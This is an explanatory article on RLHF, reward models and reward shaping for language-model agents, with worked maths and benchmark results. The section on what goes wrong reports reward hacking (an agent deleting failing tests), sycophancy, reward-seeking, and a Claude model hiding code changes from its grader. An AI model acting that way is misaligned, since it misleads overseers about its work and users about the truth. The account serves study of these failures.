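# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Reward Shaping for Language-Model Agents: How They Work and Where They Fail

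## What are RLHF and reward shaping, and what are they used for in training agents?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to turn raw language models into assistants. It is also still one of the methods used to train agents, which are language models that browse the web, write code or operate other software on a person's behalf. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to the original one to speed up learning or steer behaviour. It matters most for agents, because an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

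### Policies, rewards and trajectories

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, a language model is called a policy, which means a probability distribution over the system's next output, given what it has seen so far.

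A reward is a number that scores an attempt. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that its attempts earn more reward on average. For a request $x$, possible replies $y$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. A model that answers correctly 30% of the time has an average reward of 0.3, and training raises that average by making correct answers more likely.

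A large language model (LLM) agent works over several turns, in each of which it produces an output, usually a command to a tool, and the environment returns a result. For example, suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a subscription program. The program computes each customer's renewal date by adding one to the year, and it crashes for anyone who signed up on 29 February because the next year has no such date. According to the bug report, these customers should renew on 28 February. The agent searches the files for the renewal code, opens the right file, writes a short script that triggers the crash, edits the function and runs the tests. One test fails, so it edits the function again and reruns the tests, which pass. After those seven turns, it writes a closing message to the user. The full record, including every command and result, is called the trajectory.

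The grader is whatever assigns the reward. Here it could be a test suite that the agent has not seen, which includes a check for 29 February and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward because it is given once, at the end, and depends only on the result. It is also a verifiable reward because a program computes it.

### Learning a reward that nobody can write down

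Tests can show that the renewal code no longer crashes, but not whether the next programmer will find the patch readable or whether the closing message describes the change fairly to the user, and nobody has a formula for either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function would often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Demonstrations avoid this problem only when people can perform the task themselves, but people often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to describe or produce it.

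Their method therefore asks a person to watch two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. Such systems train on hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score, so the researchers trained a reward model on the human choices and used it to score the rest. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The policy kept acting and improving against the predicted reward while the person compared new pairs of clips and the reward model learned from those choices.

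With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method equalled or beat ordinary training on some games, but with real human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert. More importantly, it also worked on a task that had no reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula, which combined rotation, height and speed, produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

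*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to text, with a language model (GPT-2, with 774 million parameters) as the policy and its writing as the behaviour to judge. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model to the original 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons and produced what the researchers called "smart copiers", models that lifted whole sentences from the source. The labelers hired to make the comparisons liked these summaries, possibly because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) responded in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by supervising labelers more closely, using larger models and collecting 64,832 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Labelers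 preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written summary 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the gain, but labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

### InstructGPT

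*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended RLHF from single tasks to general instructions with InstructGPT, a model built from OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token of internet text, where a question may be followed by another question instead of an answer, so predicting well did not make it a good assistant. The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, and trained the model in three stages.

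In the first stage, labelers wrote the replies they wanted to see, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. Labelers wrote most of these too, because OpenAI's customers did not yet send many requests phrased as instructions.

For the second stage, the team gathered about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from customers. The model produced between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a labeler ranked them. Ranking four replies gives 6 pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36. The team then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to give the higher-ranked reply in each pair a higher score.

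The last stage used about 31,000 further customer prompts and needed no human labels. The policy started as a copy of the first-stage model. It answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm updated the policy to favour higher-scoring answers. A penalty for drifting away from the first-stage model kept the policy's answers close to text that the reward model could score reliably.

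Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The judges were similar to the people who supplied the training signal, so these comparisons test whether training achieved its goal more than whether the goal was right. A separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarisation, where a reply should contain only what is in the source, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. Measures of social bias did not improve.

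The training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original next-token training into the last stage, but scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below GPT-3's.

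InstructGPT also picked up habits from its labelers. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that it hedged because their instructions had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain things. They described the model as aligned to a specific group, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed rules that OpenAI's researchers wrote.

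OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, through which developers use its models. It suggested that InstructGPT's training mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data of GPT-3's original training.

### The mix of rewards in 2025 and 2026

In InstructGPT's training, each trajectory was a single turn, with one prompt, one reply and one score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two later waves of training that made trajectories longer. In the first, developers trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length, using a reward for correct final answers instead of a model of human preference. In the second, starting in 2024, they applied outcome rewards to agents, whose trajectories run from 10 turns to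 more than 100. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

Learned human preference is now one of several rewards used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT, first training them to imitate ideal responses and then applying reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources. These rewards reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) groups current practice into RLHF, verifiable rewards and rubric rewards. For rubric rewards, a language model judges a response against each of several written criteria, and the training software combines the verdicts into a score. According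 to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference models apply almost anywhere but are opaque and need human comparisons, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. The same paper cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubric-guided and programmatic rewards have a place in large-scale training.

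Applied to the 29 February bug, the signals would divide the work roughly like this:

| Reward signal | Grader | What it could score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference | Reward model trained on human comparisons | Clarity of the closing message | Comparisons by people who can judge the work |
| Verifiable reward | Test suite | Whether renewal falls on 28 February | Tests that cover the real requirement |
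| Rubric or written rules | Language model acting as judge | Whether the agent left unrelated code alone | Good criteria and a competent judge |
| User feedback | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user was satisfied | Users who notice mistakes |

Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each signal. Suppose the tests have a weight of 0.8 and a reward model's score for the closing message has a weight of 0.2. An attempt that passes the tests but ends with a poor message (score 0.2) earns 0.84, while one that fails the tests but ends with an excellent message (score 1) earns 0.2. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the first attempt earns 0.52 and the second earns 0.6. Training would now favour the attempt that fails the tests, even though the test results and message scores are the same as before.

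Developers more readily disclose which training signals they use than how much weight each one gets. OpenAI did not give their weights. Anthropic's public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) describes post-training meant to align the model's behaviour with a written constitution, and training data that may include users' feedback and bug reports. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it "plays a crucial role" in training. Neither document states how much of the reward comes from human comparisons.

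### Shaping the reward, and what can go wrong

To shape the coding agent's reward, a designer might keep the point for passing the hidden tests and add a tenth of a point for reproducing the crash before editing anything. An agent that never fixes the bug would still learn something useful from its failures. Some researchers use the word "shaping" more loosely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* uses it for any choice of what to reward and by how much, including rewards for style and length.

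Human feedback can itself shape the reward. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot stood upright, and the robot learned better from their feedback than from artificial feedback that exactly tracked the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, overtaking is hard to discover by random play, but raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score.

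All these signals are proxy rewards, which training optimises in place of the quality that designers want. In an early experiment that OpenAI described, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

Some faults come from the human raters. Their ratings are unreliable (InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time), and their approval can teach sycophancy, which is agreeing with, praising or validating a user against the evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Other faults get worse as a model is trained harder to maximise its reward. In over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality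 falls. Reward hacking is earning a high reward by means that defeat its purpose, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test so that the visible tests pass. A model may also become reward-seeking, choosing its behaviour according to what it predicts its grader will reward. Agents that edit files and run commands have many more ways to exploit a reward than a model that only writes replies. Anthropic reported that during some of Claude's training exercises, the model hid code changes from the automated system grading its work so that the work would pass.

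## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

A reward model has to give every output a number, but the people who supply its training data usually just compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Suppose the coding agent that fixed the 29 February bug writes two versions of its closing message. In message A, it names the function that changed and explains that the affected customers now renew on 28 February. In message B, it says only that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. A rater can pick the better message without a scoring scale. To mark each message out of five, the rater would need to decide what a 3 means and apply that standard consistently over thousands of messages, and another rater's 3 might mean something different.

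Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes training on rankings as common practice, with ratings often kept as extra information. With some rating tools, people rate how much better the preferred output is on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers have typically reduced the rating to a plain choice between the two outputs before training. That choice records only which output was preferred, so both could be poor and the reward model could still learn from the comparison.

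### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, researchers assume that every output has a hidden quality score and that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one output to the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of paired comparisons in 1952. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of output $A$ for request $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is

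$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If their scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time.

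Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of $\sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all comparisons. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. Each comparison then contributes the loss

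$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives message A a score of 2 and message B a score of 1, so it predicts a 73% preference for A. If the rater picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the rater picks B, the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. The slope of the loss determines how far the scores move:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(\text{chosen})} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(\text{rejected})} = 1 - \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}).$$

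Each update therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. With a step size of 0.1, the two cases look like this:

| Rater's choice | Loss | New score of A | New score of B | New gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as predicted | 0.31 | 2.027 | 0.973 | 1.05 |
| B, against the prediction | 1.31 | 1.927 | 1.073 | 0.85 |

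The unexpected choice moves the scores almost three times as far as the expected one. If 73% of raters pick A, the frequent small increases in the gap balance the less frequent large decreases, and the gap stays at 1. If every rater picks A, the gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

Real training changes scores indirectly, by adjusting the reward model's parameters. Because all scores depend on the same parameters, one comparison of two closing messages also shifts the scores of similar messages. This is why a reward model can score outputs that nobody has rated.

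### Turning a language model into a scorer

Most reward models begin as language models. A language model converts its input text into a long list of numbers, the vector $h$, and its last layer converts $h$ into a score for each possible next token. For InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed this last layer and trained the rest to output a single number. Reward models usually compute this number as a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + b$. Here $h$ is taken at the final token of the reply, so it depends on the request and the entire reply.

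Each ranking by InstructGPT's labelers became a set of pairs. Ranking A over B over C over D, for example, gives AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. With $K$ replies, there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and each reply appears in $K-1$ of them. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, because for a prompt with nine replies the network processed each reply only once to cover all 36 pairs.

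To test whether reward models could predict the choices of people whose comparisons they hadn't been trained on, the team split the labelers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time, leaving out a different group each time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the group left out. The first figure is about the same as the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, 73%.

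Some newer reward models, called generative, keep the language model's ability to produce text and use it to write an assessment before giving a verdict. In experiments reported in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output only a number did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion. The generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

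### What the scores mean, and what they assume

Adding 100 to the score of every reply to one prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores, so the predicted preferences and the loss stay the same. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons can therefore identify the true reward only up to a shift that may differ for every prompt. If a closing message scores 3 and a poem scores 1, that doesn't show that the message is better, because no rater compared the two. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0, but one shift for the whole model cannot put different prompts on a common scale.

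The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale, so the preferences it predicts must follow a consistent order. If A scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above C, the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its completeness, each 73% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three messages the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

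The formula also assumes that all raters share one standard, since it has no term for who made the choice. Suppose half of the raters always prefer the detailed message A and the other half always prefer the short message B. The loss is then lowest, at 0.69 per comparison, when the two scores are equal. Raters who saw no difference and tossed a coin would have produced the same scores. If the split is instead 60% for A and 40% for B, the loss is lowest when A scores $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher than B, and a policy trained on that reward learns to favour detailed messages for everyone, including the 40% who prefer short ones. More comparisons from the same people would measure the split more precisely but not resolve it. InstructGPT's reward model was only slightly less accurate on labelers left out of its training data, which suggests that the labelers shared a standard, but OpenAI had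 hired and instructed them as one team.

### How researchers test reward models

The standard test gives a reward model outputs whose correct ranking is known and counts how often it scores the best one highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category has prompts with several equally good answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, the reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above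 any wrong answer.

Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, came first with 84.1. It scored 98.4 for staying on topic and 96.7 for safety, but only 66.3 for following precise instructions. The 4-billion-parameter model in *BiArbiter* (2026) had the same weakness, scoring 95.6 for staying on topic and 44.4 for following precise instructions. Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. One reward model in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) scored 93.6 on RewardBench, 75.7 on RewardBench 2 and 67.9 on a test of agreement with human preferences.

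Most of these tests use single replies. For agents, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which tests how well reward models compare whole trajectories of tool use, based on factors such as how well the agent planned and whether it recovered from errors.

### Does a better test score produce a better policy?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness depends on how the developer uses it. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, a task that closely resembles the benchmark. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on 16 candidate answers per question and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they picked.

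The link between benchmark scores and policy quality was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The same team trained one starting policy with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies than these because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

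Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also needs the scores to differ noticeably among the outputs the policy is likely to write. Suppose the policy nearly always writes one of three closing messages, and the reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Even if this order is correct, the policy gets almost no signal about which message to write more often. Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores the reward variance. They proved a lower bound on the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold.

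They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong existing reward model standing in for human judgement. They used it to make a second reward model that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences in reward. This second model improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combined measure of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy on outputs from other models was −0.51, but that figure rests on only six reward models, one of them deliberately compressed, so it does not show that accuracy is harmful. Over longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could decline.

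Several other experiments found a similar gap between reward models' test scores and the results of training with them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) used two generative reward models with comparable benchmark scores to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that among reward models that performed alike in best-of-n sampling, some quickly degraded the policy under PPO. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that partly trained reward models sometimes produced better policies than the fully trained versions.

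Tests of individual taste are no better at predicting how reward models will perform in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks whether a reward model can follow one user's preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. For two rival benchmarks, the correlations were at most 0.14. A low accuracy score is thus a good reason to reject a reward model, but a model with a high score still needs a trial run with the intended policy.

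### Biases towards length, confidence and format

A reward model learns whatever features predict the raters' choices. If raters tend to pick longer or better-formatted answers, length and formatting will raise the score even when the content is wrong. The RM-Bench benchmark measures this for style. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a reward model does well on it only if it scores substance above polish. In results reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), older reward models were right on only 42% to 63% of the hard questions, where presentation favours the wrong answer, compared with 50% for random guessing. One scored 88.9% on the easy questions but 42.1% on the hard ones. The best recent model reached 93.5% after training on 40 million preference pairs, but a small model from the same family scored only 54.8%.

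Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, carried out a broader audit of five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 family (including the RewardBench 2 leader), one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on the DeBERTa language model. Most of their questions had known answers, so they could change a reply's wording without changing whether it was correct.

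To test for length bias, the researchers paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a padded version of it (477 words). An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after the researchers' correction.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
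|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. The four newer models have the opposite bias and chose a wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

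The researchers measured the bias towards confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. Hedging correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the mathematics questions, the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Training on such scores can reward a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

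The audit found two other biases that had received little attention in reward models. All five reward models scored correct answers differently depending on where they appeared in a list of options. They also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation between scores and these styles averaged only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

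### Removing a bias from inside the model

The correction by Fein and colleagues works on the vector $h$ from which the reward model computes its score. They collected vectors for two sets of replies that differed only in the unwanted feature, such as padded and concise answers to the same questions. Subtracting the average of one set from the average of the other gives a direction, $p$, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each vector that lies along that direction:

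$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and 1 means complete removal. If the score is the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, this changes it by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. For example, a reply with $p \cdot h = 3$ loses 1.5 points at full strength if $w \cdot p = 0.5$. The method needs no retraining and relatively few labelled examples.

The correction nearly closed the length gap in DeBERTa and narrowed it in the other four models, though the change in the Skywork Llama model was too small to be statistically reliable. DeBERTa ended up near 46% for both kinds of answer, so removing the bias did not enable it to recognise correct mathematics. The average penalty for hedging shrank from 9 to 31 points to within 4 points of zero, and the RewardBench 2 leader now scored the hedged correct answer above the blunt wrong one 68.1% of the time. But the correction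 also weakened a useful preference. When the newer models could already recognise the right answer, they had nearly always scored its plain version above the hedged one, and after the correction they did so only 56% to 77% of the time.

The strength of the correction also needed tuning. In another test, the researchers labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the reward model's preferred label correlated with correctness. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork Qwen 8B model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model, where half strength left it roughly unchanged. The correction reduced position bias sharply in DeBERTa but only slightly or not at all in several other models.

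Combining the length, position and hedging corrections lowered general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues' formal test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread between the top five models on the leaderboard, so the small measured drop is more reassuring than passing the test. In best-of-n sampling with 64 candidates, the length correction improved win rates on general requests for four of the five reward models and raised average accuracy on mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%.

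Two biases remained. The researchers could not make the models agree less with users' wrong answers without making them agree less with right ones or causing other harm. They judged the models' sensitivity to particular writing styles too entangled with content to remove using a single direction.

They did not train a policy on the corrected scores, and training can expose problems that a test on fixed answers misses. One example is a common and simpler remedy for length, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the reply. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, applies such a penalty to rewards from the Skywork Qwen 8B model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a similar penalty, using the RewardBench 2 leader as the reward model. As they increased the penalty, average replies shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the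 policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Hedges add words, and reward models already give them lower scores, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the policy stops exploiting one bias and starts exploiting another. They proved that no test on a fixed set of outputs can reliably distinguish substitution from a real improvement, even if the testers know the true reward. Developers have to train or sample from a policy with the corrected reward and check its outputs for other changes, including in confidence and sycophancy. The team reviewed 30 published correction methods, including the one by Fein and colleagues, and found too little reported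 evidence to rule out substitution for any of them.

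## How does the reward change the model's behaviour?

Training turns the grader's scores into new probabilities for the model's outputs. RLHF does this by maximising the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### The objective

For a request $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (a frozen copy of the starting model), the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

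The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. To compute it, we divide each output's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over the trained policy's outputs. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is 0. If the reference policy writes two replies equally often and the trained policy writes only one of them, that reply has become twice as likely, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

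The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. At β = 0.5, each nat of KL divergence from the starting model subtracts half a point of reward. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one gives training more freedom to increase reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably and also discourages it from giving one high-scoring answer every time. The penalty does not reliably prevent over-optimisation, which a later section covers.

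### The ideal solution

This objective has an exact solution. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator gives every output a weight, equal to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing the weights by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into probabilities:

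$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of 0 only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Suppose the coding agent ends its work with one of three messages. The terse one says the bug is fixed (probability 0.6, reward 0). The partial one also names the function that changed (probability 0.3, reward 1). The full one adds the new renewal date (probability 0.1, reward 2). At β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the third row.

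| β | Terse | Partial | Full | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The arbitrary shift in a reward model's scores for each prompt has no effect here, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. The scale does matter, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A value of β from one project is therefore of little use in another whose reward model has a different scale.

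### Rare outputs and new abilities

The solution only reweights what the reference policy can already produce. An output with a probability of 0 stays at 0, whatever its reward. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly 0, though, so a high enough reward can make a very rare output common. For example, a message might have a probability of one in a million and score 10 points more than every other message. At β = 1, its weight grows about 22,000-fold and its probability rises to about 2%. At β = 0.5, its weight grows about 485-million-fold and its probability exceeds 99%. This is valuable if the message deserves its score, but if the reward model has overrated it, training can turn a very rare mistake into the model's usual output.

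Real training can only reward outputs that the policy produces. With 64 attempts at the prompt, the chance of producing that message at least once is about 0.006%. Training may still reach it gradually, since rewarding similar but more common messages also changes the probability of the rare one.

Experiments on mathematics support the idea that training mostly reweights answers the model could already produce. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning made a 7-billion-parameter model's most frequent answer correct more often, but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When its answers were sampled at random before training, the model solved these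 problems 23.5% of the time on a single try, and it solved all 29 within 64 tries. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses. In the same experiments, longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

The limit depends partly on which problems the policy can learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used large numbers of samples to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. It then added a teacher's guidance to a few of them so that some attempts succeeded and reinforcement learning could build on those successes. This increased the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary training did.

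### PPO: small steps, with a running forecast

Computing $\pi^*$ directly would require the total weight of every possible reply, so algorithms work from samples. The basic method, called a policy gradient, estimates each sample's advantage $A$ and moves the parameters in the direction

$$A \,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

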